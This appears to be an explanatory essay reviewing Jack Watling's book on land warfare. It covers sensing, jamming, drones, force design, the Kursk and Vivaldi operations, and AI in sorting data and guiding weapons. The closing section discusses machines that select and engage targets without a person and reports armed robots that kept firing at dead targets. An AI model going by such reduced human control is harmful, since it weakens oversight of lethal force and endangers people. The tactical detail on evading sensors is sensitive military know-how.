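# Jack Watling's "The Arms of the Future": sensing, uncrewed systems and AI in close combat

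## The book, its author and its central claim

*The Arms of the Future: Technology and Close Combat in the Twenty-First Century* is about how armies fight on land and how new technology should change how they organise themselves. Its author, Jack Watling, studies land warfare at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. Bloomsbury Academic published the book in October 2023, about nineteen months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. "Close combat" in the subtitle means ground fighting between forces near enough to see and shoot directly at each other.

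Watling began as a journalist, writing for Reuters, The Atlantic, The Guardian and others, according to his Pan Macmillan author page, *Jack Watling*. His doctorate was on British policy towards civil wars in the early twentieth century. He has since worked in Iraq, Mali, Rwanda and across NATO countries, and extensively with the Ukrainian armed forces, according to RUSI's *Dr Jack Watling*. He also helps the British military develop its ideas about how it will fight. He published a second book, *Statecraft*, in 2026.

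In a review for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Frank Hoffman of the US National Defense University says *The Arms of the Future* draws on interviews, reports of experiments, and direct observation of exercises and current wars. Robin Smith, in *Book Review*, also mentions case studies and first-hand accounts from soldiers, policymakers and technologists. Watling gives an example of his fieldwork in *Automation Does Not Lead to Leaner Land Forces*, a February 2024 article in War on the Rocks. In June 2022 he travelled with a Ukrainian reconnaissance unit that wanted to fly a camera drone over Russian positions. Although the drone could fly itself, eight people had to take a convoy of vehicles into no-man's-land, set up a communications array and hold their position for several hours. Other specialists surveyed the radio traffic beforehand and studied the pictures afterwards.

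Watling's access is the reason to read him, but it also means that readers have to take a fair amount on trust, because research of this kind is hard for an outsider to check. Bronk and Watling (2024) acknowledge in *Mass Precision Strike*, a study of drones for land forces, that secrecy and commercial sensitivity often prevented them from attributing their data, and that they looked for matching public sources where they could. Watling is also, in part, judging institutions that he advises.

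### Combined arms, fires and loitering munitions

The book is about combined arms, which means using infantry, armour, artillery, engineers and other branches together so that each covers the others' weaknesses. In an attack on a trench behind a minefield, for example, artillery fires on the defenders to keep their heads down while engineers clear a lane through the mines, which would otherwise stop the tanks. The tanks then drive up the lane and shoot at any defenders who still fire back, drawing fire that would otherwise fall on the infantry. The infantry follow in armoured carriers, then climb out and clear the trench with grenades.

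The same logic applies to newer weapons. In *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, Watling (2025) describes Ukrainian units that jam enemy drones' radio links during an assault. The jamming also hampers their own drones, so the units use unguided artillery for much of what the drones would otherwise do, because ordinary shells need no radio link.

"Fires" is the military word for attacks from a distance with artillery, rockets, missiles or loitering munitions, such as a gun crew shelling a supply depot on the far side of a hill. A loitering munition is a flying weapon that can wait over an area before diving on a target. A crew might send one to circle above a wood where they suspect there is an anti-aircraft radar, and the weapon dives when the radar switches on. In Nagorno-Karabakh in late 2020, Azerbaijan used loitering munitions, drones and precision-guided missiles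 to defeat better-trained Armenian troops in prepared defences. In its *Approach to Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, the British Army (2022) took that war as a warning about what its own soldiers would face.

For almost a century, the components of combined arms hardly changed. RUSI's *Combining the Arms of the Future*, the description of the research project that led to the book, lists them as armour, artillery, infantry, engineers and signals, all manoeuvring aggressively for advantage. Better vehicles made the combination faster and deadlier but left its components the same. *Book Shelf 24-18 ~ The Arms of the Future*, by the naval blogger Rocky Mountain Navy, quotes Watling's statement of purpose from page 7, which is to work out what "a competitive combined arms formation will need to comprise" now, and where armies must give up one advantage to gain another. Watling proposes to assess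 technologies together, asking which of them help each other and which are impractical. In RUSI's view, studying drones or AI in isolation hides the supporting systems that make them usable as weapons.

### Bolting new technology onto old structures

Watling's central claim starts from a complaint, which Hoffman quotes, that armies are mostly trying to "retain tried and tested structures while adding new capabilities onto their platforms". A platform is whatever carries the weapons and sensors, such as a tank or an aircraft. Under this approach, an army keeps its tanks and tank battalions, and gives each tank a jammer, a new radio and perhaps a drone of its own.

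Hoffman reports that Watling's objection concerns inefficiency and added cost. Part of that cost comes from weight, as Bronk and Watling explain for small aircraft. A heavier load needs more power, which requires a larger battery, and the larger battery needs a bigger airframe, which in turn needs more power to stay up. A modest extra requirement can therefore produce a much larger and more expensive machine. In *From Multirole to Modularity*, Watling argues that three decades of low-intensity wars produced platforms with so many features that armies can afford only a few, and that the platforms' scarcity makes them vulnerable. He would rather spread the features across many simpler machines.

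Uncrewed vehicles also need people to support them. During trials on Salisbury Plain and in the United States, Watling saw self-driving vehicles drive into ground too soft to hold them. These vehicles are too heavy to lift, so a battalion that adopts robot machine-gun carriers also needs a tow vehicle, a crew to operate it and mechanics to maintain it. A mechanic who can repair the carriers' tracks may well be unable to debug their software.

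Fitting better equipment to each tank is expensive and does not remove the original difficulty. On page 23, in a passage that Rocky Mountain Navy quotes, Watling points out that a brigade that intends to fight as a formation has to concentrate to some extent, and that it raises dust and noise when it does.

Watling's remedy is to design the force from its tasks upward. An army would first list what it must do, such as finding the enemy, striking from a distance, taking a building and keeping its own soldiers supplied. It would then work out what each task demands when the enemy is watching, and only then decide how many units it needs and of what type. Watling's preference for specialised units follows from this method. According to Joshua Huminski in Wavell Room's *#WavellReviews the Arms of the Future*, Watling thinks generalist units are adequate for peacetime but specialised ones are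 far more valuable in war.

Armies were already receptive to this argument before Watling's book appeared. The British Army made much the same point in January 2022, using the history of the tank. In 1916 the British used tanks to support infantry in the existing way of fighting. The tanks caused shock at first but failed to win the war as hoped. By this account, the German army of 1939 built a new way of fighting around them. British planners concluded that robots would change little unless soldiers learned to fight differently.

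Yet their timetable began with the approach Watling criticises, adding robots to a light brigade's existing structure by 2025. Brigades with robots built in by design would follow by 2030, and a whole division by 2035. That order is defensible, because an army that may have to fight next year cannot disband itself for a redesign, and its soldiers learn what robots are good for by using them. The disagreement is therefore about whether the additions are a step towards a new structure or a substitute for one, which a plan alone cannot settle. By November 2026 Watling was working within the same constraint. RUSI's *Integrating Tactical UAVs into the Infantry Battalion*, which he wrote with Robert Tollast, recommends trade-offs inside existing formations but still holds that drones require changes to a battalion's structure, training and logistics.

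### From mechanised to informatised warfare

Watling describes the underlying change as a shift from mechanised to informatised warfare. In mechanised warfare, which is built around armoured vehicles, a commander gathers tanks, infantry and artillery where the enemy does not expect them, breaks through, and keeps moving so that the defenders cannot recover. Informatised warfare centres on gathering information, getting it to the people who need it, and denying it to the enemy. In a passage that Huminski quotes, Watling argues that a force with enough sensors and fires can destroy one without them, and that sending in more units only raises the weaker side's casualties.

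"Informatised" should not be read as "automated". In *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare*, a RUSI commentary from November 2026, Noah Sylvia finds that the effort to join separate systems into a coherent digital whole has mattered more to Ukraine's successes in the field than AI and automation have.

The book has thirteen chapters in three parts, and the table of contents in Schweitzer Online's *The Arms of the Future* gives the first part the title "From Mechanised to Informatized Warfare". Each of its five chapters takes one problem:

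- "Navigating the Transparent Battlefield" deals with visibility: so many sensors now watch the ground that large forces can hardly move or gather unseen.
- "Contesting the Spectrum" concerns the electromagnetic spectrum, the range of radio and other frequencies on which radios, radars, drones and jammers depend, and which each side tries to use while denying it to the other.
- "When Protection is an Illusion" argues that weapons are improving faster than the means of stopping them.
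- "When the Tail Needs Teeth" is about supply and support units, which long-range weapons can now reach in areas that used to be safe, and which therefore need protection of their own.
- "Blood in the Streets" turns to cities, which armies must still be able to capture and which swallow large numbers of troops.

The demand for massed troops in cities conflicts sharply with the others, because massed troops are easy for sensors to find and for long-range weapons to hit. In Part Two, Watling tries to reconcile them. He begins with a chapter on battlefield geometry, meaning where units stand in relation to each other and to the enemy's weapons. He then gives a chapter each to manoeuvre, fires, assault and support, the four components of his proposed force.

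Part Three places that force alongside air, naval, space and cyber forces, considers which reforms should come first, and ends by discussing land power as an instrument of policy. Huminski lists the priorities as networks, shooters, sensors, urban training and layered defence. He also identifies the main practical difficulty, which is that no Western army can design its force from scratch as Watling could. Mehran Khan, in Eurasia Review's *The Arms Of The Future*, adds that Watling names attachment to legacy systems (page 191) and shortage of money as obstacles.

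### Remote control, automation and autonomy

Uncrewed systems, meaning aircraft or ground vehicles with no one aboard, appear throughout the book. Discussions of these systems often don't distinguish clearly between remote control, automation and autonomy.

A person steers a remote-controlled machine the whole time. First-person-view drones, for example, are small and cheap, and both sides in Ukraine use them in huge numbers. The pilot watches live video from the drone's camera and flies it into the target. The pilot has to stay still while flying and needs a connection with almost no delay.

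An automated machine follows rules that people set in advance, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. Phalanx, an air defence system in British service, detects incoming threats and responds faster than a human operator could.

Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without a person directing each step. The British defence laboratory defines it more narrowly, as the ability of a system to use AI to choose its own course of action, rather than only follow rules, and to cope with situations nobody programmed it for. Ghost, a small helicopter that British forces were trialling in 2022, comes closer to this definition. It flies itself and uses image-analysis software to identify and track targets.

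The boundary between automated and autonomous systems is disputed, as the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022) shows. For example, operators of Brimstone, a British missile first used in combat in Afghanistan in 2009, can set a search area in advance, and the missile then finds, tracks and strikes vehicles there using its own sensors. One engineer might say the missile is following a fixed rule, while another might say it is making a decision. The British defence ministry uses five broad levels, from "human operated" to "highly autonomous", instead of a single dividing line.

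It helps to ask which tasks a machine does alone. The Reaper, a large armed drone, can fly itself, but people authorise its strikes. The Ukrainian camera drone of June 2022 flew autonomously but needed eight people on the ground.

### Scope, and the trouble with techno-thrillers

Watling writes about conventional war between armies, mostly at the tactical level of single battles and the units that fight them. Huminski notes some attention to supporting aircraft. Hoffman warns that readers interested in irregular warfare or special forces will find little. This narrow scope leaves room for detail. Huminski says few other books properly examine how much battery power a unit needs, or what happens to a drone when someone jams it. The scope also limits the book's conclusions, which concern brigades facing an enemy with good radar and long-range rockets and apply little to hunting guerrillas.

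Huminski reports that Watling opens the book by criticising techno-thrillers as a guide to future war. The best-known example is *Ghost Fleet*, a 2015 novel by Peter Singer and August Cole about the next world war, and Huminski complains about how often people in and around the Pentagon recommend it. Watling faults this sort of thinking, and some wargames, for assuming the best case. The right soldier always has the right weapon and ammunition in the right place, and the squad rarely meets an enemy it is unprepared for. Watling does not object to invented scenarios as such, since Khan mentions that Watling uses them himself to show how the parts of his force would work together.

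Bronk and Watling complain that writers on drones tend to describe a quadcopter costing around $2,500 and then credit it with abilities that would need processors, batteries, sensors and radio links unlikely to be viable below about $80,000. At those prices, one drone with the abilities described would cost an army as much as thirty-two of the cheaper ones.

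## Why armies can no longer gather unseen, and the force Watling proposes

Watling argues against the brigade as armies now organise it, starting from three trends: sensors detect things from further away, weapons have longer ranges, and munitions land closer to their targets. Garicano's November 2026 review, *How should armies fight?*, explains that the combination matters because a massed surprise attack fails if the enemy detects the vehicles while they are still assembling and begins shelling them minutes later.

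The argument depends on all three trends. A defender who can detect a column 50 km away but has no weapon that can reach it can only prepare for the attack. A defender with long-range guns but poor sensors does not know where to aim them, and one whose shells scatter widely may run out of them before stopping the column.

### What the sensors detect

Hiding is hard because each type of sensor picks up something different. Moving-target radar sends out radio waves and picks out echoes whose frequency has been shifted by an object's movement. It works at night and through cloud, but it loses a vehicle that stops. Acoustic sensors detect engine noise, and Garicano mentions one that a single soldier can carry and that can identify a tank from ten kilometres away. Thermal cameras show warm bodies and engines against cooler ground. They have made night less safe, though not at long distances, according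 to *The added dangers of fighting in Ukraine when everything is visible* (2025), an article in The Economist.

Other receivers pick up radio emissions, including those from a soldier's phone. Two receivers in different places each take a bearing on the signal, and the transmitter is where the bearings cross. Commercial satellites photograph supply dumps and vehicle parks, and their owners sell the pictures. Civilians also photograph passing convoys and post the pictures online.

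In his Australian Army Journal article *Dynamic Support Relationships in Modern Combined Arms Operations*, Watling describes observation in Ukraine as densest within 15 km of the front and gradually thinner out to 200 km.

### A brigade on the move

On page 23, in a passage reproduced by Rocky Mountain Navy, Watling imagines a brigade preparing to attack. It has 80 to 120 tanks, 30 to 70 artillery pieces and 800 to 1,400 infantry, as well as engineers, mechanics, medics and supply troops. A hundred tanks driving 100 metres apart would alone take up ten kilometres of road. Days before they reach their assembly area, civilians have photographed them and uploaded the pictures. Others have bought satellite images of the supply area while soldiers were still setting it up. Once the columns move, an enemy radar operator 50 km behind his own air defences cannot miss them, and an aircraft sent to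 destroy the radar would first have to get past those defences.

Watling seriously doubts that "the current force" can achieve operational surprise, meaning surprise on the scale of a campaign. His conclusion does not rule out every kind of surprise.

Garicano's figures show how much easier it has become to hit what the sensors find. Eighty years ago, heavy artillery firing at 16 km missed by an average of 50 metres. In tests today, it misses by an average of two metres at 70 km. A circle with the average miss as its radius has shrunk about 625-fold, from about 7,850 square metres to about 12.6, which is less than the area of a tank.

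This compares unguided shells then with guided shells now, so the difference reflects guidance more than better guns. Guidance can also fail, and in his 2025 paper on Ukrainian assaults, Watling calls jamming of navigation signals crucial to spoiling precision strikes. Shells that follow a laser spot are immune to that jamming, but somebody has to keep the laser on the target.

An attacker who reaches the front with his force intact may still lack local superiority. Ukrainian troops routinely mine likely routes while the Russians are still assembling. Defenders in neighbouring sectors can fire across unit boundaries, so the attacker may outnumber the troops in front of him without outgunning the defence. A few well-chosen hits, for example on mine-clearing vehicles, also stop the attacker's different arms from working together.

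### Armour, radios and supply

The traditional response would be heavier armour, which Watling thinks offers poor value. In a passage quoted in Hoffman's Modern War Institute review, he writes that lethality is improving exponentially while protection improves only logarithmically. With logarithmic growth, going from 10 to 20 tonnes of armour would add as much protection as going from 20 to 40. Lethality and protection seem hard to measure on one scale, so his words are better read as a description of diminishing returns. The underlying problem is that a tank needs armour wherever a weapon might hit it, because the weapon has to get through in only one place. Designers put the thickest armour at the front, but many newer munitions dive onto the roof.

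Extra armour also makes the vehicle slower and leaves less weight for its gun. Watling discusses this trade-off on page 68, according to Ahmad's (2025) review for the Centre for Aerospace & Security Studies in Islamabad. Watling therefore prefers active protection, which detects and defeats an incoming weapon before it hits. For example, a turret-mounted radar might detect a rocket and trigger a small charge that destroys it in flight. Such a system can cover the roof without tonnes of extra steel, although a volley of cheap drones could exhaust its charges. Watling would also make tanks lighter. In Huminski's summary, the tank may still be useful but needs lighter armour and a lighter main gun.

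Ukraine's experience supports Watling's proposal for a lighter tank more than his preference for active protection. Ukrainian commanders told him that Western tanks were too heavy and too hard to repair, so the number of usable tanks fell quickly. But he also found that suitably modified armoured vehicles could survive 10 to 15 hits from first-person-view drones with repairable damage. One platoon had used the same four captured Russian tanks for more than a year, taking between two and twelve hits per operation and regularly replacing the armour. This passive protection works because the drones carry small warheads and mechanics repair the damage quickly.

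RUSI's *Competitive Electronic Warfare in Modern Land Operations*, by Watling and Noah Sylvia, points out that every soldier now carries electronic equipment, which improves coordination but means the whole force emits signals an enemy can detect. A headquarters that exchanges messages with all its companies stands out as the point where the signals meet. If it stops transmitting, it becomes harder to find but less able to command. Ukrainian units have partly avoided this trade-off by giving each element its own satellite terminal and placing the terminal away from the troops. The Russians detect scattered terminals that look alike, so they may know that troops are in an area but not which troops or exactly where they are.

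Supply units used to rely on distance for safety. In Ukraine, a company can now strike out to 15 km, a brigade to 40 km and a division to between 90 and 120 km. Half of all casualties occur behind the front line. Trucks carrying ammunition are often easier to hit than the assault troops waiting for it, so an attack can stall even when the leading soldiers are winning. Dispersing the support units makes them poorer targets for artillery but leaves each one more exposed to small raiding parties. Huminski reports that Watling therefore wants medical and engineering units to have better armour of their own.

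### Why cities matter more

If open countryside is deadly, soldiers will look for cover in cities, where buildings block cameras, absorb shells and let troops move between positions without crossing open ground. Garicano quotes a Ukrainian battalion commander who told Watling, "I don't need reinforcements, I need buildings to fight from." Civilian phone traffic in cities also masks military signals.

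Watling does not recommend simply retreating into towns. An army that gives up the countryside will be surrounded, and it still needs a way to attack. According to Ahmad (page 103), Watling uses Ukraine, Nagorno-Karabakh and the siege of Mosul in Iraq to show that an army must also be able to capture cities. In Ukraine, both sides' loss rates have tended to rise inside towns, forests and other complex terrain, even though these places offer protection from long-range weapons.

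### The four systems

Watling's proposed force divides this work among four systems. Hoffman gives the fullest published description of the force and notes that Watling offers it as an illustration, not a template.

| System | Main task | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre | Scouting, screening and stopping enemy scouts | A battle group of four companies: reconnaissance, light cavalry, mechanised infantry, and support with headquarters |
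| Fires | Finding and striking targets at a distance | Command, target acquisition, lethal and non-lethal fires; the weapons form three layers: long-range rockets, cannon and loitering munitions |
| Assault | Taking cities and other strongpoints | An urban assault battalion with three armoured assault companies, an engineer company and a robotic systems company |
| Support | Keeping the other systems working | Command, mobile support units, protection for supply hubs, electronic warfare and information operations |

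Watling's largest change is to the meaning of manoeuvre. His manoeuvre troops are small, mobile groups rather than a mass of tanks. They destroy enemy sensors, deploy their own, and screen the rest of the force by standing between it and the enemy's scouts. Heavy vehicles belong mainly to the assault system, which stays back until there is a target worth assaulting.

Each assault platoon has six vehicles. Two are tanks weighing no more than 54 tons, with active protection against weapons that strike from above. The other four carry cannon of 30 to 60 millimetres, which can suppress defenders and shoot at drones. These four vehicles are there mainly to get the tanks and infantry close enough to fight.

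Hoffman was at first surprised that Watling's design has no separate system for command and reconnaissance. Watling treats command as a way to keep the other parts aligned and supplied, and draws on the sociologist Anthony King's argument for sharing decisions among more people. Hoffman thinks this part of the design needs more work.

### Opening a window

The four systems make sense only with Watling's idea of how an attack should run. The force stays dispersed while it destroys the enemy's means of observation. The assault troops then gather, take one objective and spread out again during the short time when the enemy cannot see well enough to aim.

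Watling's 2025 paper describes how some of the better Ukrainian units do this, over five to ten days. They start by shooting down Russian reconnaissance drones and suppressing air defences, so that their own drones can survey the area. Next they destroy guns, jammers and drone crews up to 30 km beyond the contested ground, and mine the roads so that the defenders get no supplies or replacements. They then hit the individual fighting positions. Each of these stages takes a day or two. The assault follows quickly. Drones pin the defenders down, jammers and artillery suppress them, and infantry arrive in armoured vehicles. Once the infantry have taken the position, fresh troops replace them and dig new trenches, because the Russians know exactly where the old ones are.

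Commanders try to start the assault in bad weather or at thermal crossover, the time of day when bodies and the ground are so close in temperature that thermal cameras show little contrast. This advantage lasts until the enemy gets new drones into the air. If Russian jamming disrupts the attackers' fires before then, the infantry can be pinned in the open when the drones arrive.

Ukrainian officers put losses in successful attacks of this kind at about 5% in favourable terrain and 10% in unfavourable terrain, against up to 50% in failed assaults that did not use these methods. Watling acknowledges that the figures come from two commanders. Comparing successful attacks with failed ones also exaggerates the benefit of the method, and the units able to use it are better trained and equipped than most. Watling estimates that one attacking company needs a battalion's worth of supporting assets.

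### Kursk, August 2024

On 6 August 2024, Ukrainian forces crossed into Russia's Kursk region and caught the Russian army unprepared. After 18 days they held about 1,270 square kilometres, according to *How Ukraine Overcame the Transparent Battlefield to Achieve Operational Surprise in Kursk* (Boyer and Becker, 2024), an analysis for the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command. The attack achieved operational surprise, which Watling had doubted was possible for a current force.

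Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, used the case to argue against the idea of a "transparent battlefield". Writing for the Lowy Institute, he called the term inaccurate because seeing more is not the same as understanding, and no satellite or drone can show what a commander is thinking. He credited the Ukrainian success to good intelligence, deception, secrecy, timing and Russian overconfidence.

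Part of the explanation is that the Russians had fewer sensors. Boyer and Becker describe a sector held by poorly trained conscripts, with fewer small drones and jammers than elsewhere on the front. Ukrainian crews used first-person-view drones to bring down Russian reconnaissance aircraft, and jamming appears to have disrupted Russian communications. This fits Watling's advice to attack the sensors first.

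But the Russians also failed to act on what they did see. Wilson Center's *Ukraine's Gains in Kursk Show How Official Loyalty Overrides Truth in Russia* cites a Bloomberg report, based on a source close to the Kremlin, that the head of the Russian military, Valery Gerasimov, dismissed warnings of a troop build-up as much as two weeks before the attack. Moscow showed signs of grasping the situation only on the fourth day of the attack. Euromaidan Press' *Russian authorities failed to act on warnings before Ukrainian attack, documents show* adds that documents seized by Ukraine record months of ignored warnings. Ukraine had made the build-up easier to misread by announcing that one of the brigades involved was going to Vovchansk, on another part of the front, and by telling soldiers the real plan only hours beforehand. Some senior officers of that brigade thought the order to enter Russia was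 a bluff.

Kursk therefore refutes the strong claim that the enemy will detect and then destroy any concentration of forces. After detection, somebody still has to interpret the picture, believe it and give an order. Kursk does not refute the weaker claim that a large force can rarely gather without leaving evidence. Watling also allowed for deception, and Hoffman quotes him as writing that "it is in casting illusions that armies can regain survivability".

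If every surprise counts as a failure of interpretation, no surprise could count against the theory. An attack on a crowded, alert part of the front would be a fairer test.

### The front in 2025 and 2026

Most of the front looks much as one would expect from Watling's premises. Ukrainian soldiers live underground, sometimes for months and hundreds of metres from the nearest friendly unit. They hold towns such as Pokrovsk and Kostyantynivka where they can. Russian infantry creep forward in groups of two to five. They hold thermal sheeting away from their bodies and hang a torch between their legs to see their feet. Between 1 and 24 August 2025, Ukrainian reconnaissance detected only 23 Russian tanks within 70 km of the front, compared with 470 on the southern axis alone in May 2023.

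Even with fewer sensors watching the battlefield, neither army would find a large attack easy, because Ukraine is short of infantry and Russia sends its infantry forward barely trained. Still, Sutton (2026), in *The drone revolution is different at sea to on land*, argues that drones give a well-prepared defender on land the overall advantage, and that the zone where nobody can safely move keeps getting deeper.

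Operation Vivaldi, fought near Lyman in Donetsk region in 2026, comes closest to the fairer test. The attackers were Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, including the Third Assault Brigade, which Garicano singles out for fighting as Watling would want. *Assaut*, by the French military writer Michel Goya (La voie de l'épée, 2026), describes the opening on 22 May. The corps created a temporary "blinding bubble" by neutralising Russian observation drones, jamming radio links and striking command posts and supplies. It then sent a full mechanised battalion in light armoured vehicles against the village of Nove, the first attack on that scale for a long time. The Third Assault Brigade pushed south to cut off the Russian salient, advancing methodically in platoons.

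Goya reports that the Russian 20th Army noticed none of the preparations, although it had been fighting in the area for a year. The corps had camouflaged its movements, enforced strict secrecy and kept some new equipment out of sight until the day of the attack. Goya concludes that transparency still does not prevent surprise, which supports Ryan. But the attack followed the sequence Watling recommends. *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia's drones out of the fight* (Zoria, 2026) cites the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, which noted that armoured vehicles later reached heavy fortifications without coming under drone attack.

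The blinding was never complete. *How Ukraine outmaneuvered Russian troops in Operation Vivaldi* (Terajima, 2026) describes a soldier who crossed a minefield and a river under artillery fire before a swarm of drones started hunting him. The operation also made modest gains, retaking about 88 square kilometres between March and October, according to the figures in *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power* (Axe, 2026). Ukraine had taken about fourteen times as much in Kursk in 18 days, against an enemy who had hardly been watching. The force that gathered for the attack on Nove was a battalion, only a fraction of the brigade on page 23.

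## Uncrewed systems, autonomy and AI in finding and striking targets

Ukraine's advance in Operation Vivaldi depended on both flying Ukrainian drones and disabling Russian ones. A drone is useful only while its battery lasts and its crew can control it, and the enemy can attack both the crew and the radio link. Huminski writes in his Wavell Room review that Watling sees drones as "just one tool among many". The people and systems behind a drone matter as much as the aircraft, as does combining its pictures with other information. Hoffman's Modern War Institute review contrasts Watling's view with that of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who concluded after visiting Ukraine that drones alone would wage future wars.

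### What keeps a drone useful

Watling says in Forces News' *Drones alone not the future and will not replace soldiers on battlefield*, an interview from around the time of the book's launch, that "the bit that flies is very easy to make." It is harder to get the drone to the right place, extract its data quickly and update it so that it still works the next day. Flying at night requires expensive thermal cameras. Watling attributed 80% of casualties in Ukraine at that time to artillery, often with drones correcting the aim. A drone crew sees where the first shell lands and tells the gunners how far off it was, so they need fewer shells to hit the target. Wilson Center's *Reimagining Warfare*, a podcast about his 2024 drone study, concludes from the same reasoning that drones complement artillery rather than replace it.

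In their study, Bronk and Watling explain why cheap drones need expensive support. Jamming brings down more small drones in Ukraine than guns and missiles do, and a side's own jammers cause a significant share of those losses. Crews therefore need a current map of the frequencies they can use in each area, and only satellites are likely to provide one in enough detail over a wide area. The map also goes out of date because the enemy adapts. In mid-2023, a new control or navigation system worked at its best for about two weeks, and within six to twelve weeks the enemy had learned enough to start jamming or deceiving it along the whole front.

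Drones' effectiveness also depends on the skill of their operators. According to Ukrainian general staff data, effectiveness on some types of mission rose from 10% to as much as 70% when a dedicated drone unit flew them. Some of that difference may come from better pilots and equipment rather than from how the units are organised.

In the drone battalion Bronk and Watling propose, the long-range reconnaissance company has 36 people in its vehicle crews and can keep three drones in the air continuously. That is twelve people for each drone in the air, not counting the battalion's intelligence staff, repairers and programmers.

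### Robots for the assault and loitering munitions for the fires

Ahmad cites pages 135 to 143 for the assault battalion and its robotic systems company. Neither Ahmad nor Hoffman lists the company's machines, but Watling's War on the Rocks article suggests why he would group robots instead of giving one to each squad.

In the article's example, a squad of twelve soldiers is split into three teams, two to assault and one to cover them with machine-gun fire. A tracked robot cannot climb into a building or take charge of prisoners, so the two assault teams stay as they are. The robot can take over the covering fire, and in tests such robots have been more accurate and responsive than human gunners. But somebody has to stay with the robot, and that person needs a companion in case one of them is wounded. If the squad also has a drone, its pilot sees only what the camera sees and needs protection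 too, so the squad becomes deadlier but still needs as many soldiers.

Grouping the robots somewhat reduces the number of people needed, because two operators can oversee all the weapons of an anti-tank platoon. But the support company then needs more people to maintain the machines, and somebody still has to keep watch at night. Watling has also seen a farm gate stop an autonomous vehicle. A city has many worse obstacles, which is a good reason to put the robots in the same battalion as the engineers.

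Ukrainian assault units have since found a similar role for robots. In his 2025 paper, Watling reports that they prefer to mount supporting machine guns on ground robots, because a gun that fires continuously from outside a prepared position attracts return fire. They also use robots heavily for resupply.

Combining loitering munitions with rockets and cannon in the fires system makes sense because they suit different targets. A loitering munition can look for a truck that has moved since it was last seen, which an ordinary shell cannot do. A shell arrives sooner, usually carries more explosive and still works in bad weather or heavy jamming, so it is better against a bunker whose position the gunners know.

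The Ukrainian units Watling studied in 2025 had a low opinion of powered bombs, which fly to their targets without a pilot. The bombs rarely succeeded, were easy to intercept and often carried too little explosive. The units still found them worth using when they were cheap enough to launch in large numbers, because the enemy then had to defend many more places.

### Sorting what the sensors collect

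In close combat, AI can sort sensor data, guide a weapon that has lost contact with its operator, or choose what to attack. These jobs differ in difficulty and in how much harm a mistake can do.

Huminski reports that the book stresses turning many streams of information into one coherent picture. Watling's *Supporting Command and Control for Land Forces on a Data-Rich Battlefield* (2023), published three months before the book, describes how AI might help. Sensors now collect more data than radios can transmit or staff can read. An F-35 fighter, for example, generates far more data than it can transmit in flight. Most of the data can wait until the aircraft lands, provided that an onboard system picks out what must be sent sooner. A drone could likewise send a short list of objects and their locations instead of continuous video, using less bandwidth and giving the enemy fewer emissions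 to detect.

Machine learning can also extend the range at which sensors detect things. A person watching a screen notices whatever stands out from the background, whereas a model trained to detect the features of a particular object can recognise a vehicle from a signal too faint for a person to notice. But the same method can miss things that a human sentry would find suspicious. US Marines once fooled a Pentagon research robot by hiding in a cardboard box as they moved.

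Watling also sees a use for AI sorting in headquarters, where it could do much of the routine preparation for a plan. He compares it to satellite navigation, which lets one driver do what once took a driver and a passenger with a map. A headquarters with fewer staff is easier to split up and hide. More ambitiously, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used AI to recognise patterns of Russian artillery fire that tended to precede an attack.

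By November 2026 such tools were widespread but still narrow, according to Noah Sylvia's RUSI commentary on Ukraine. The main limit is data. Models need large amounts of accurate data for training and use, but Ukraine's forces are so decentralised that they often struggle to get reliable data even for a routine picture of the battlefield. Planning software that suggests courses of action shows promise, but it needs good data, a capable model and staff who know its weaknesses, and few headquarters have all three. Bronk and Watling anticipated part of this problem in 2024, when they wrote that AI speeds up the planning of drone missions but cannot generate the terrain and radio data that the plans depend on.

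Watling observed in 2025 that Ukrainian drone operators could already see far more targets than they could hit. Help with deciding which to hit first would probably be more useful to them than detecting more.

### Guiding a weapon after its link fails

When jamming cuts the video from a first-person-view drone, the pilot can no longer steer it. One answer is "pixel lock". The pilot picks a target on the screen while the link still works, and the software only has to keep the drone pointed at that part of the image for the rest of the flight.

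Sylvia finds that Ukrainian systems frequently use machine vision to identify and track objects, and simple AI models to navigate where satellite signals are unavailable. The commentary links to a Ukrainian defence ministry announcement that more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision are in use against Russian targets.

A Ukrainian drone commander told Watling in 2025 that his pilots "would never use pixel lock" while they still had video, because it was far less effective than a pilot against most targets. It was more useful against equipment with a regular outline, such as an antenna. His account is consistent with the software's wide use, since mediocre guidance is still better than none once the link has gone. Some crews protect the link without AI by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect.

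Ahmad writes that Watling considers autonomy crucial for staying competitive and, in certain cases, for "near-invulnerability" (page 78). The wording is Ahmad's paraphrase, and it appears in a summary of Watling's views on protection, between the claim that lethality has outpaced armour and the preference for active protection. The remark may therefore be about protection rather than a prediction of unstoppable robots.

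In that context, the remark could refer to an active protection system, which must act by itself because it has to respond to an incoming rocket faster than a person could decide. It could also refer to a weapon that doesn't depend on a radio link that could be jammed. Neither would make a machine hard to destroy in general, so the remark is weak evidence for anything beyond autonomy in particular functions.

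### Choosing targets without a person

In debates about autonomous weapons, a human "in the loop" must approve an action before the machine takes it, while a human "on the loop" watches and can intervene. Smith reports that Watling discusses machines that select and engage targets without human intervention. Such machines might be more precise and kill fewer civilians, but it is unclear who would answer for their mistakes. Smith calls these arguments well-trodden but thinks Watling adds insight into what they mean for attack and defence.

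Ahmad seems to disagree, complaining that the force design makes no mention of "the role of intelligent systems in guiding land forces". The two reviewers are probably describing different things. Smith is writing about the whole book, and RUSI's page for it lists autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence among its subjects. Ahmad is writing about the force design and knows that it includes robots, since the same review lists its robotic company. Ahmad presumably means software that helps commanders direct their troops, which is the subject of Watling's separate 2023 paper. None of the book's thirteen chapters is devoted to AI or its ethics, so whatever Smith has in mind must be part of a chapter on something else. Smith doesn't quote any of it, so its length and Watling's conclusion are uncertain.

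Watling's other writing is clearer about human control. In the 2023 paper, he considers it unrealistic to keep a human in the loop for most AI tools, because waiting for approval would cancel out the time they save. He is referring to tools that plan routes, prepare staff work and combine sensor data, and he accepts that some decisions require human judgement. In War on the Rocks, he takes a similar view even of armed robots, and wants a person to supervise them without approving each action. He has watched such robots keep shooting at targets they had already killed.

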